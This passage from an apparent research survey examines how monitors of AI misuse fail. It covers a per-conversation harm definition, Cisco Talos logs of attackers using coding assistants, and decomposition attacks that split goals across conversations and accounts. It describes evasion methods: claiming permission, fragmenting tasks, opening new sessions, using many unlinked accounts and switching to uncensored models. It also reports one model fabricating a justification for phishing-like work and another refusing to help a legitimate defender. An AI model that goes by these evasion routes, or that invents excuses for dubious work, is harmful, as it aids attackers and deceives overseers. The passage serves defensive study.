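The definition counts only the information in the conversation, so it puts the harm-enabling turn too late for a user who already knows half of what they need. In the number game from section four, someone who already knows five of the ten bits needs only five more answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the right turn can vary with the attacker's prior knowledge and the choice of judge, and they describe their labels as estimates. A cautious developer could assume that every user is well informed, but this moves the harm-enabling turn earlier for everyone. If the imagined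 user lacks only one fact, almost any relevant fact could be the last one, and the monitor would refuse the harmless-looking steps that the definition was meant to allow.

Harm can also depend on who is asking. Cisco Talos, a group at Cisco that studies cyberattacks, uses the term "safety penalty" for safeguards that refuse to help legitimate defenders. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was dealing with a break-in, and its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data. The same analysis might help an intruder learn what the victim had found. Under the formal definition, the intruder's conversation has a harm-enabling turn and the defender's does not, even if the text is identical, because their goals differ. Choosing a better moment to stop the conversation cannot resolve this case, and asking users about their purpose relies on them to tell the truth.

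### What attackers' own logs show

In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) of Cisco Talos analyses prompt logs from computers on which criminals and other attackers had run AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The logs contained no sophisticated jailbreaks. Simply claiming to have permission was enough to get the model to comply "most of the time". Biasini doesn't give a percentage or the number of requests, so we can't tell how often such a claim failed.

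The sample is also unusual. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the researchers found the logs because attackers had accidentally exposed them online. Attackers this careless may also use cruder methods than more careful ones. The logs are good evidence that simple methods work on real products, but weak evidence about how common each method is. They also suggest that many attackers don't need gradual escalation.

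Two cases resemble the failures in this section. In the first, a late block outside the laboratory, a model objected to helping with a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic only after the operator already had it. In the second, a model helping with a bulk-email operation called it close to phishing, but withdrew the objection when the operator claimed that the recipients were the company's own users. The model even invented an explanation for evidence to the contrary. Elsewhere the operator had described the same address lists as belonging to separate outside audiences. A monitor able to compare the two statements might have caught the contradiction.

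*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes attackers who spread projects over several sessions and files, with each piece small enough to look harmless. One toolkit assigned the work to more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Axios reports that some attackers started a new session partway through a task to get around restrictions.

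### Goals that no single conversation contains

The number game shows why splitting a goal across conversations defeats even a perfect version of TurnGate. Suppose the user asks for one binary digit of the secret number in each of ten separate conversations. Each conversation reveals one bit and has no harm-enabling turn, but together the ten digits give the user the whole number. In the terms of section two, detecting this attack requires an observation scope of several linked conversations, but TurnGate observes only one.

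Independent requests can work better than a single conversation. Brown and colleagues compared Crescendo, which uses one conversation, with decomposition, in which a weak model splits each question into innocent-looking parts and combines the strong model's answers. They used the 50 biology questions and allowed up to twelve calls to the strong model per question. On GPT-5, direct questions produced correct answers 1.3% of the time, Crescendo 13.0%, and decomposition 45.3%, or 50.6% with a specially trained weak model. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused direct questions less often, Crescendo and ordinary decomposition each reached about 53%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

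Real misuse can be just as fragmented. Brown and colleagues describe people who used chat models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. These applicants asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do. Only the combination of requests was suspicious, and the requests could have been spread over several conversations.

### Reviewing accounts instead of conversations

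The natural response is to monitor each user across conversations. Brown and colleagues propose a defence in which a provider keeps each user's past requests and replies under a stable account, looks for signs of misuse in the accumulated record, and blocks the user if the evidence is strong enough.

The evidence for this approach is encouraging but limited. Brown and colleagues found that account-level defences were promising, but that many existing detectors were poor at recognising the patterns. *Magnet* (2026) applies a similar idea by tracking the capabilities a user has accumulated across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) provides a benchmark for such systems, but only 12 of its scenarios are designed to be undetectable within a single session. Providers do ban accounts, as OpenAI did in the cases in section three, but these bans don't show how many other such users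 the providers missed.

Account-level review works only if the provider can tell which requests belong together. Sun and colleagues study what happens when an attacker spreads a task over identities that the provider can't connect. Suppose ten accounts each ask for one digit of the secret number. They might belong to ten strangers who each learn little, or to one person who learns the whole number. If the provider's records are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies on those records must treat both the same way. More computing power or a better model doesn't help, because the records don't show who will combine the answers.

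Sun and colleagues prove that the outcome then depends on how honest users behave. If honest users return to recognisable accounts and attackers arrive through new ones, a new account is a useful warning sign. If honest users often have new accounts too, stronger protection blocks more of them. Even when honest users do return to recognisable accounts, protection fails if attackers can retry. In experiments with 91 tasks, they allowed defences to block at most 1% of harmless requests that resembled parts of an attack, and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten defences they tested either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits.

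*TwinGate* (2026) instead looks for related requests in traffic that a provider can't trace to particular users. In its own tests, it did much better than other defences against split goals. Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version, and their general result held for it too. Matching requests by content can reveal that several people want pieces of the same thing, but a class of students with the same assignment would look much like one attacker with many accounts.

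Better identification would help, but it would reduce privacy. To review accounts, a provider has to keep conversations longer and link them to a person, including conversations about health, legal trouble or other private matters. Shen and colleagues recommend user consent and limits on storage and access even for a monitor that reads one conversation at a time. The case for such limits is stronger when the record covers months. Strict identity checks would also exclude some people who can't or won't prove who they are.

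Several people may also share an account, as in a family or a company, and their unrelated harmless requests can look like parts of a plan when a monitor reads them together. Axios reports that some of the attackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using stolen company accounts. A review of such an account could lead the provider to block the company's employees along with the intruder.

Some attackers move work to a model the provider can't monitor. One in the Talos logs gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the weak model that splits the question and assembles the answer runs on the attacker's own computer, so even a provider that reviewed every account would not see the finished result.
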